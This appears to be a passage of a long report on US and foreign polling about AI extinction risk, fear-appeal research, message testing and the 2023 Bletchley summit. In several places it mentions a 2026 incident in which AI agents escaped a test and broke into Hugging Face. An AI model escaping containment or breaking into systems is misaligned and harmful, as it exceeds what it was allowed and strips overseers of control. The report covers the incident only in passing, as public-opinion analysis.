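In April 2023 several polls asked about AI and extinction within two weeks of each other, so time can't explain the differences between them. YouGov ran some of them, and the research group Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 adults online to replicate and extend YouGov's first survey.

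| What people said in April 2023 | Share |
|---|---|
| They were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race (YouGov) | 46% |
| AI was at least somewhat likely to end it (YouGov) | 44% |
| Extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years (Rethink Priorities) | 22% |
| Extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years (Rethink Priorities) | 9% |
| AI was the likeliest cause of extinction (Rethink Priorities) | 4% |

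All five can be true of the same public. Someone who fears nuclear war most and AI second counts towards the 46% but not the 4%. Someone can also be concerned about a danger they think is unlikely, as parents are about a child crossing the road. The short time frame matters too, since more than half of those who thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years didn't think it was that likely within ten.

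Subtler changes made much less difference. In the first survey, YouGov asked about concern after asking whether AI would overtake human intelligence and quoting the pause letter's phrase "profound risks to society and humanity." Critics suspected that this had frightened people into a gloomy answer. In a follow-up survey of 1,000 citizens, YouGov moved the pause question to the end, placed AI among eight other threats, and skipped the concern question for people who had already called the danger impossible, and the result was again 46%.

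YouGov also randomly assigned people to three versions of a question about the six-month pause. Support was 57% among people shown no arguments, 61% among those shown the signatories' fears, and 60% among those shown both the fears and the critics' reply. The type of question (rating one danger, choosing among several, or judging the odds by a certain date) appears to affect answers far more than the warning that comes before it.

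Just mentioning a cause can increase concern. In the follow-up survey, only 43% were concerned about the human race ending for any reason, even though "any reason" includes AI. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, in which a detailed possibility seems more likely than the broader one that contains it. AI Impacts offered a similar explanation for the inconsistent answers in its 2022 survey.

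### AI and real asteroids

YouGov's follow-up survey also shows how the public compared AI with actual asteroids in the month *TIME* published Tegmark's essay. These are the shares who were at least somewhat concerned that each threat would end humanity:

| Threat | Concerned, April 2023 |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
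| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

More people already worried about AI than about asteroids, so comparing AI to an asteroid was a poor way to make it more frightening. Nuclear weapons would have been a better choice for that purpose. Tegmark, though, chose an asteroid because he expected people to agree on what to do about one.

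The order was reversed in the August 2025 survey, which let people choose up to three of the most likely causes. Nuclear war came first (55%), followed by climate change (34%), pandemics (26%) and an asteroid or meteor (22%). AI came fifth (16%), only five points ahead of the bees dying out (11%).

The type of question had changed too, so the results don't show that Americans had stopped worrying about AI and started worrying about asteroids. Most people know that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, which makes an asteroid an obvious choice for the *most likely* cause of extinction, even for people who never worry about one. Asteroid 2024 YR4 had also been in the news that February. Whatever the reason, the public ranked the two risks in the opposite order to Toby Ord.

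Limiting the number of choices also distorts comparisons between parties. Only 12% of Democrats chose AI, compared with 18% of Republicans. But 56% of Democrats and only 12% of Republicans used a choice on climate change, so Democrats had fewer left for AI.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Dario Amodei's essay led to a rush of new polls. Quinnipiac University asked about a threat to human survival in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico survey by the research firm Public First, in which people rated the risk that AI would destroy humanity. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an October survey by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. The Argument, an American magazine, had asked voters about extinction in early summer.

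| Pollster | When and who | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September; US adults | They were concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% (38% very concerned) |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September; 2,064 adults | There was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity | 63% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Ended 5 October; 3,526 registered voters | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% |
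| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | October; US adults | There was a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June; 3,008 voters | Extinction from AI was likely | 27% |

The percentages fall as the claim gets stronger. The highest figure comes from a question containing both "could" and "potentially," and someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of ending humanity could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about that. In the Politico poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The first two groups total 37%, close to the 33% who saw a "high risk" in the ABC poll. So about a third of Americans seem to think the danger is serious, and another third will agree that there is some danger.

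None of these figures can be compared with the 4% in the Rethink Priorities poll to measure a change since 2023, because the questions were different. Someone in Quinnipiac's 73% could still think nuclear war was the most likely cause of extinction, so the comparison would wrongly suggest that fear had grown eighteenfold. Pollsters would need to repeat Rethink Priorities' question to find out whether the 4% has grown.

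Two other September polls asked about harm in general. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use AI to harm others. When Quinnipiac made people choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 adults, ending on 20 September, in which 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society. That matches Quinnipiac's percentage, but the Reuters/Ipsos question was about company behaviour, and someone who has never thought about extinction could easily agree.

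News reports about these polls were sometimes less precise than the poll questions. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) has the subheading "About two-thirds of respondents warn of moderate risk." In fact, 26% saw a moderate risk, and 63% saw a moderate or greater risk. "Warn" is also too strong a word for choosing an answer in a questionnaire.

Voters can worry about extinction from AI without making it a political priority. In the poll for The Argument, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. The poll came before the summer's incidents, so the 6% may have risen. Extinction also isn't the top concern when pollsters list it with other dangers from AI. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 73% who saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems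 and 65% who saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs.

### Other countries

Far less evidence comes from outside the United States. After the warnings of September 2026, YouGov published an article headlined *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. "The impact of AI" covers much more than extinction, and a rise in worry in the week of the warnings may not have lasted.

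In Russia, Naked Science and the pollster Russian Field asked 1,800 adults in 2026 whether fears that AI might escape human control were justified. Komsomolskaya Pravda reported that 18% called them definitely justified, 41% leaned that way and 31% thought them exaggerated. (The newspaper's text says "more than 60%," but the figures add up to 59%.)

The Russian poll is a single snapshot, but its answers differed by age. Among Russians over 60, 68% thought the fears were justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. In YouGov's April 2023 survey of Americans, younger people were more worried, with 60% of adults under 30 concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. The questions and years differ, so the polls don't prove that the two countries are opposites, but they are a reason not to assume that American opinion represents everyone's.

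### Does the timing fit?

If coverage moves opinion, concern should rise after bursts of warnings. The American data allow a rough check.

| Period | In the news | What happened to opinion |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to April 2023 | ChatGPT and the pause letter | Awareness rose from 7% to 12% |
| April 2023 to December 2024 | The one-sentence statement on extinction, then the fight over OpenAI's leadership | Awareness reached only 15% by April 2024, and concern in YouGov's surveys fell |
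| March to June 2025 | *AI 2027* | Concern in YouGov's surveys rose from 37% to 43% |
| August 2025 to October 2026 | Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's resignation | Awareness rose from 24% to 34% between December and August, but the Reuters/Ipsos figure stayed about the same |

YouGov's figure for concern fell by three points between April and November 2023, even though hundreds of experts signed the extinction statement in May and newspapers around the world covered it. This does not fit easily with the idea that warnings drive concern. Coverage may still have had an influence, since Noah Wilson complained that it soon moved on, and concern may have faded with it. Testing this would require monthly counts of the coverage.

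The rise in concern about extinction in the spring of 2025 looks more like an effect of media coverage, because the scenario *AI 2027* came out that April, but Americans had begun to turn against AI before then. YouGov found that the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March and 47% in June. The June increase in concern about extinction may have been part of this wider change of mood.

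Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of respondents who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, before that year's incidents. In September, after the break-in and weeks of alarming news, it was 53%. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 50% of Americans felt more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025 and 52% a year later. In spring 2026, 46% of the 1,099 citizens surveyed by YouGov (2026) expected AI to have a negative effect on society, almost the same share as in June 2025.

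In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 people, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The margin of error on the September figure is nearly three points, and the August figure has its own margin of error, so chance could account for the difference.

A large, general swing in opinion after the summer's coverage is therefore unlikely. The coverage fits better with two narrower changes, the rise in the Observatory's awareness figures and the growing worry among liberals. Otto guesses that faster progress in AI, the "rogue AI summer" and the media attention may have caused the rise in awareness. The Observatory's August survey came before Coxon resigned, so his warning can't have contributed to the 34%. Because the Observatory has no figures between December and August, nobody can tell whether awareness jumped in July or had been rising gradually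 since New Year.

### Personal use and job fears

Millions of people started using AI during these years, and seeing a chatbot write a good essay might have alarmed them more than news coverage did. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age may explain some of this gap, because younger people were more worried and may also have used AI more often.

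The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike AI may avoid it.

For the Annenberg survey, researchers interviewed 1,241 people twice, in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. AI use didn't grow between the two rounds. The share who had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month fell from 38% to 34%, and the share who hadn't used it at all rose from 16% to 21%. So it's hard to attribute the rise in awareness during 2026 to heavier use, at least up to mid-July. But people didn't report hearing more about AI either. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount was 78% in the first round and 76% in the second.

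Opinion of AI's impact on the country also stayed about the same, with 42% expecting it to be negative in the first poll and 39% in the second. But opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%. Americans changed their minds within four months about something that might affect their electricity bills, and it didn't take a prediction of human extinction to change them.

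Fear of losing work is another possible explanation. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 62% who saw it as a danger to humankind. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that a poll by the Associated Press and NORC found concern about jobs in both parties. CBS found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Someone who dislikes AI because it threatens jobs may well choose the pessimistic answer about extinction too.

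Job fears can help explain why so many people are uneasy about AI, but they don't explain the changes over time very well. The share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, according to YouGov, while concern about extinction rose during the last few months of that period. The share worried about their own job or hours stayed nearly flat, at 35% in both July 2023 and June 2025 and 36% by spring 2026.

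### Party cues

People often take their opinions from politicians they trust. Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax," while Bernie Sanders wants federal action. YouGov found that liberals grew more worried while conservatives' level of worry did not change, as we would expect if voters were following these cues.

The partisan split also seems recent. In October 2025 data from Clearer Thinking, a website about psychology and decision-making, political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. By September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

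Party cues are an imperfect explanation. Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, has also called for federal action, so Republicans hear both messages. The size of the gap also depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 72% of people on the left and 61% on the right saw at least a moderate risk, and 17% of each group thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. CBS concluded that views don't closely follow party. The Clearer Thinking study covered 16 concerns rather than extinction alone, so it is an imperfect baseline for measuring the change.

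The split between liberals and conservatives is still the best evidence against the idea that reading about extinction is enough to make people afraid. Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-leaning ones between 2022 and 2024. If exposure alone were enough, conservatives should have become at least as worried as liberals. Liberals may have seen more warnings in 2026, after that count ended, or the two groups may have read the same warnings and trusted different people to interpret them.

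### Incidents or coverage?

Of the other possible explanations for changes in public opinion, the incidents themselves are the hardest to separate from the coverage, because almost nobody experienced them directly. Everyone else learned about the break-in at Hugging Face from a report, a social media post or another person. The break-in prompted the coverage and couldn't have changed these people's minds without it.

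Researchers could separate the effect of the event from the effect of how journalists reported it. If awareness rose because AI agents had broken into a company, a dry account would have had much the same effect as a headline about the end of humanity. If awareness rose because of the framing, readers of the dry account should have changed less. National polls can't show this because they average both groups of readers together.

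Asking people what they have read doesn't solve the problem either. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If these people turned out to be more worried than the rest, the news might have worried them, or they might have followed it because they were already worried. The same applies to the December 2024 survey, in which 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall.

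Annenberg surveys the same people repeatedly. If its researchers added a question about extinction and recorded which outlets each person used, they could check whether readers of alarming coverage changed their views more than people who had started out equally worried but read calmer coverage. They would have to start before the next incident to have a record of what people thought beforehand.

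## Do extinction warnings lead people to act or to turn away?

Americans' opposition to new data centres in their areas grew quickly in 2026, even though their view of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. People can fight a data centre at a planning meeting, but it's much harder to know what to do about human extinction. Campaigners therefore disagree about whether to mention extinction. Some expect fear to make people demand action. Others expect most people to avoid the subject, refuse to believe the warnings, or decide that nothing they do will matter.

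Psychologists have studied these reactions for decades, mostly with warnings about health and safety.

### Fear works better with a remedy

A fear appeal is a message that describes the harm people will suffer if they don't follow its advice. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 participants. On average, people who saw a frightening message moved further towards its advice than people who saw a milder message or none. The difference was 0.29 standard deviations, so roughly 61% of those who saw the frightening message scored above the comparison group's average. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

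Their score combines attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and behaviour is the hardest of these to change. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured behaviour, and it found that including a fear appeal in a flipchart about tetanus did not increase vaccinations.

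Fear appeals also work better when they include an efficacy statement, which tells people that the recommended action works or that they can take it. According to the theory described in *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, people who feel threatened try to control the danger if they can see an effective response. If they can't, they try to control their fear by avoiding the message, rejecting it or playing down the threat. *Appeal to fear in health care* reports that Janis and Feshbach described three defensive reactions to fear in 1953, including aggression towards whoever gave the warning.

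Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, used 158 comparisons between groups to examine two kinds of efficacy statement separately. One kind tells readers that an action works, as in "Vaccination is the best protection against tetanus". The other tells them that they can do it, as in "You can easily choose a secure password". Fear appeals had more influence on intentions and behaviour when they told people that the action worked, but telling people they could do it made no measurable difference.

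There is much less evidence that fear changes behaviour if we count only the strictest experiments. *Threatening communication*, by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, included only studies that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured behaviour, and found just six. Bigsby and Albarracín report that frightening messages in those studies had no clear effect on behaviour overall, but worked better when efficacy was high.

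A petition against superintelligence has some of the features that make fear appeals work. It is easy to sign, and it asks for a single action, which Tannenbaum and colleagues found more effective than asking for a repeated one. But unlike a tetanus vaccine, which protects the person who gets it, a signature achieves nothing unless many other people sign, a government listens and rival countries agree to stop. An honest warning about AI extinction is therefore weakest on whether the action works, the factor Bigsby and Albarracín found most important.

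Campaigners can do something about this. Noah Wilson, the campaigner who ran the pilot study of educational texts, found it helped to tell sceptical friends and relatives that worldwide concern had reduced the danger from nuclear weapons. He offers this only as his own experience, but the nuclear example is a kind of efficacy statement, because it tells people that public pressure has worked before. Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) reports that Albarracín, who worked on both reviews, advised against relying on fear alone.

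Bigsby and Albarracín also looked at messages that cast doubt on their own advice, and these didn't do measurably worse. This slightly eases the worry that a bleak article will make readers give up. But one of their examples told people that breast self-examination was less effective at detecting cancer, which is a much milder message than a warning of human extinction.

### Do reminders of death make people defensive?

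The argument that extinction warnings lead people to turn away relies on terror management theory, which holds that people cope with the anxiety of knowing they will die by clinging to their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. The theory implies that someone who believes technology always turns out well would respond to a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by becoming more confident in technology.

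The theory has inspired hundreds of experiments. Researchers typically remind some participants of death and then check whether they defend their country or values more strongly than the others do. *Managing the terror of publication bias*, an early version of a review by Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, covers 860 published studies and concludes that some of the effects are real.

Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a critic's analysis of the published review, reaches a much harsher conclusion. The main problem is selective publication. If 20 laboratories test an effect that doesn't exist, about one will get a significant result by chance, and if only that laboratory publishes, readers will think the effect is real. Chen and colleagues found clear signs of this. They estimated that the studies with significant results had an average power of only 19–25%, which is the chance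 that an exact repeat with new participants would get a significant result again. The average group in these studies had about 28 people, and Chen and colleagues recommend 200.

Replication Index argues that the data can't rule out that all the significant results were false positives. Chen and colleagues think some of the effects must be real, but accept that many of the findings are probably spurious. Someone planning a campaign about AI would have trouble using either conclusion, because nobody can tell which findings are real.

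Several attempts to repeat the experiments have also failed. *Many Labs 4* (2019) tested a classic finding from 1994 in 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants and couldn't reproduce it under any conditions. In *Not so terrifying after all?* (2023), Treger, Benau and Timko pooled their own failed replications and found no overall effect. NHH's *New publication in Meta-Psychology* reports another failed replication, by Bjørn Sætrevik and Hallgeir Sjåstad.

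One part of the theory has held up better. Rife et al. (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested 3,447 participants in 22 laboratories and confirmed that researchers can prompt people to think about death, which is different from making them defensive about it.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested the theory's predictions about fear appeals. Of their 248 samples, 89 involved a message that mentioned death. The theory predicts that mentioning death will help when the advice also boosts self-esteem, as dieting might, and hurt when the advice is to give up something that boosts it, such as tanning. It also makes a prediction about delayed effects. The data supported none of these three predictions.

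If the theory is right, people will defend whatever they already believe, but extinction warnings could still work. A reader who already distrusts technology companies, for example, might become more hostile to them.

### Eighteen messages about AI

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, used terror management theory to argue that campaigners should stop leading with extinction. Another reason they gave is that people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself ever faster seems unrealistic. A third is that people engage better with dangers they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

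They admit that they had no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI, but they did test 18 messages, three on each of six themes, in a survey of 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the best and worst of four randomly chosen messages each time.

| Theme | How it did |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent from message to message |
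| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest, with more appeal to Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | More often among the least persuasive, but popular with people aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Low, mostly because of one unpopular message |
| Existential risk | Lowest average score |

The unpopular mental health message described AI as a good therapist until it made someone doubt what was real. People picked the other two messages on that theme as best and worst almost equally often. An average of three messages can therefore depend as much on one badly written sentence as on the subject. Trippenbach and colleagues made the messages similar in length and found that theme mattered more than style, but three messages are very few for judging every possible warning about extinction.

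According to the abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics." In the detailed results, it came last or second-last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The results also don't fit terror management theory very well. Weapons of mass destruction are an obvious reminder of death, yet messages about them did better than messages about inequality. In focus groups, people discussing children repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots. These people weren't avoiding the subject of death. A simpler explanation is that people responded to dangers they could picture.

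Trippenbach and colleagues come from the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, three organisations involved in campaigning on AI risk. They take the danger of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail. But Seismic had surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries that June and already identified jobs and relationships as promising subjects, so it had reason to favour the strategy that the message test supported.

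### What last place means

The method, called best-worst scaling or MaxDiff, has each person pick the best and worst from a set of messages, so no one can rate everything highly. In the simplest version, a message's score is how many times people picked it as best minus how many times they picked it as worst.

Suppose researchers also ran an experiment in which each person saw only one message or none and then could sign a petition. Suppose 5% of those who saw no message signed. The last two columns show two possible results for the messages, both consistent with the same scores.

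| Message | Best | Worst | Score | Signed, case A | Signed, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | +4 | 40% | 8% |
| Children | 3 | 1 | +2 | 35% | 7% |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | −2 | 30% | 6% |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | −4 | 25% | 5% |

The extinction message makes people five times as likely to sign in case A and has no effect in case B, but it scores −4 in both. This is because the scores only measure how the four messages compare with one another, and they always add up to zero. A negative score therefore doesn't mean that a message put people off, and the message with the highest score could still be a bad one.

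The test is good evidence that most Americans in October 2025 found messages about jobs and children more persuasive than messages about extinction. It can't support Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that extinction messages fail to move people, because they didn't count signatures or letters and had no control group.

They also describe the question in two ways, as asking which message would make people most likely to act and as asking which was most compelling. People can find a message compelling and do nothing about it. The focus groups suggest this happens with jobs. Participants cared a great deal about losing work but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Menon and Zhang found something similar in an experiment where forecasts of job losses raised people's concern but didn't change the policies they wanted.

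### People who expect the world to end

People who expect the world to end soon care more about preventing disasters than others do, according to *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, a 2026 study by Matthew Billet and colleagues in a leading psychology journal. This suggests that thinking about the end of the world doesn't make people give up. After six pilot studies with 2,079 people, Billet's team surveyed 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. About a third thought the world would end in their lifetime, though the national share could be somewhat different because the sample may not match the country's religious make-up.

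Billet explains in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some participants took "the end" to mean human extinction, some the collapse of civilisation, and others a transformation that might lead to utopia.

Billet and colleagues measured five beliefs about the end of the world: how near it is, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine or supernatural force will cause it, how much control the person has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. They then randomly assigned each participant one of five kinds of global risk and asked how serious it was and whether the participant would support extreme action against it. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, gives spending a massive part of the national budget on the problem and imposing martial law as examples of extreme action.

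UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* found that people who thought the end of the world was near, and people who thought humans would cause it, saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action. People who felt they had some personal control over the end were also more willing to support such action, while those who thought God was in charge of it were less willing. These patterns remained after the researchers allowed for traits such as political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking.

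The researchers were surprised that people who thought the end of the world would be good were more tolerant of the risks but also more supportive of extreme action. Billet told DW that people can better tolerate threats that others find distressing if they believe they have a personal role to play and that a utopia will follow. That might explain the tolerance, but not the support for extreme action.

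The findings suggest presenting AI as something people are building, because a company gives readers a human cause and someone to pressure, while an asteroid gives them neither. If the asteroid comparison leads readers to see AI as fate, it could weaken support for action even while making the danger seem closer. The study can't confirm this, because it covered only divine and human causes, and an asteroid is neither.

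The survey measured existing beliefs, some of them religious and probably lifelong, and reading one headline about AGI by 2028 is unlikely to have the same effect. It also can't show whether believing the end is near makes people alarmed, because people already alarmed by wars and pandemics may conclude that it is. Only about 280 people would have answered questions about technological risks, a category that included disinformation as well as AI.

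In UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, Billet says that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. That may be true of some of them, but his main finding about nearness is that believing disaster is close tends to go with more motivation to act. Both can be true if people are discouraged by feeling that they have no control rather than by believing that disaster is close.

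### Do extinction warnings get anyone to act?

Some people have acted on extinction warnings. Tens of thousands signed the 2023 pause letter. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that warnings of mortal danger moved the people who now work on AI safety, but suspect that these people are unusual. They may well be. We can't tell from the signatures, because nobody knows how many people read the letter and turned away, or how many signed it for other reasons.

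In an experiment in YouGov's April 2023 survey, support for the pause was four points higher among people who read the signatories' fears than among those who read no arguments. The warning appears to have increased support slightly, but most people supported the pause without reading it.

In Wilson's pilot, about 80% of the 100 participants said a short text on catastrophic AI risk had made them more supportive of federal regulation, and 32% said much more supportive. Each person read one of four texts. A story about people gradually losing control to AI scored highest, though chance could explain the differences between the texts. The pilot had no comparison group, and 20 of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, which makes it hard to compare these figures with YouGov's four points.

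Campaigns also don't need to persuade everyone. Suppose 1,000 people see a message about jobs, and 100 of them sign a petition but do nothing more. Another 1,000 see a message about extinction, and only 40 sign, but five of those join a campaign and volunteer in the evenings. An organiser might prefer the extinction message because it brought in five volunteers, even though the jobs message got more signatures.

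What people act for also matters. Someone who writes to a politician about jobs may want money for retraining, which would do nothing to make superintelligence safer. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and teenage suicide will lead to laws on safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, and that these laws will also help prevent catastrophes. They compare this to environmental policy, which brought together separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy. But they accept that politicians might stop at age restrictions on chatbots.

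A campaign could test most of this cheaply by randomly showing visitors to its website different versions of the same petition, including one with an extinction warning and one with no warning. It could count the signatures, then check a year later who had joined, donated or attended a protest. This would measure action directly and show whether the extinction warning drove visitors away.

### Have the events of 2026 changed the picture?

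Trippenbach and colleagues argued in 2025 that three years of prominent extinction warnings had produced no mass mobilisation and no strong evidence of growing public concern. They pointed to Google searches for "AI extinction," which had stayed very low except for a peak when the one-sentence statement came out in May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" had been close to zero until news of a teenager's suicide in August 2025. Part of their argument now looks weaker, because unprompted awareness of AI as a possible cause of extinction has since risen in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys.

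The argument that loss of control is too abstract has also become weaker. Trippenbach and colleagues use it to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, could move the public when AI warnings don't. People in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of their own cities. AI has caused no comparable disaster, but since July 2026 journalists have been able to describe real AI agents that escaped a test and broke into a company. Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that people judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example. If that's right, warnings about losing control of AI should now be more persuasive than they were in October 2025.

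People who are aware of a danger don't necessarily act on it. The case for concrete messages has held up better than the explanation of why they work. In the October 2026 ABC poll, about twice as many people saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs as saw a high risk of extinction. If someone repeated the message test today, messages about jobs would probably still do better than messages about extinction, but the gap might be smaller.

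## Has alarmed coverage changed what governments do?

Governments acted soon after both of the biggest waves of extinction warnings, in 2023 and 2026, but they rarely did what campaigners asked. In 2023, for example, campaigners called for a pause and governments held a summit instead. News coverage may have had little influence on these decisions, since ministers also hear from companies, officials and foreign governments. But we can check the order of events, what politicians said had influenced them, and how different governments responded to the same warnings.

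### The two appeals of 2023

Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no specific action, so people who disagreed about a pause could sign it. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies the letter had asked to pause.

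No government imposed the pause. In Britain, though, the official tone changed within months.

| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | The pause letter comes out. A British white paper on AI covers existential risk in four words: "high impact, low probability" |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The extinction statement comes out |
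| June | Sunak announces an international summit on AI safety |
| 30 October | US President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War |

The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) reproduces the joint statement that Sunak and the three executives issued after their meeting. They had discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats," according to Inquirer Technology's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023). Sunak had endorsed a document about existential threats six days before the extinction statement appeared, so his change of tone can't be explained by headlines about the extinction statement, though it might be explained by headlines about the pause letter.

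### What moved Sunak?

TIME's *Ground zero for AI safety* credits the extinction statement anyway, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting. They said Sunak surprised the executives by asking why they had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. The declaration wasn't public yet, so Sunak may have seen it early, or the two people may have remembered two conversations as one. If they are broadly right, Sunak was struck that the people building AI had signed, which he could have learned without any press coverage.

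Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak in organising the summit, gave a different explanation to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November (*Oral evidence*, 2023). He said the prime minister had noticed that powerful systems were surprising their own creators. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much, without knowing in advance what they could do. He called this the calm before the storm, but insisted that it was "not a doom and gloom story." His explanation did not mention the letter or the statement.

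Clifford was much closer to the decision than most witnesses, but governments like to say they responded to evidence rather than headlines. Other reports give the public warnings more weight. According to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), policymakers were "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit, just after hundreds of scientists and executives had signed the statement. Kinnard (2023) reported for the Associated Press that, at Bletchley, Sunak warned against being "alarmist" but also repeated the statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement clearly influenced his language, but it is less clear that it gave him the idea for a summit.

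Sunak also contributed to the alarming coverage himself. Two weeks before the summit, he was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm," according to Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*. Any study that finds frightening headlines and government action rising together that autumn therefore has to account for the headlines that governments caused. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* suggests, however, that he would have preferred prime-time news about driverless cars and cancer cures to "tales of large scale human obsolescence."

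### What Bletchley produced

Clifford told the committee that simply putting AI safety on the international agenda would probably have satisfied the organisers back in the summer. He listed four further results:

- 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI.
- They agreed to a report on the state of the science, with Bengio in charge.
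- Nine leading developers agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release.
- Two more summits would follow.

China signed the declaration and joined the report, but the testing agreement covered only the G7 countries and some of their partners. *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023) called the progress "limited, but meaningful" and noted that the testing plan had little detail.

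Nothing on the list slowed AI down. Governments had agreed to look for the danger, which is far easier than stopping it. The US Congress did the same when it requested an asteroid search in 1998.

### The US Senate hears the letter's signatories

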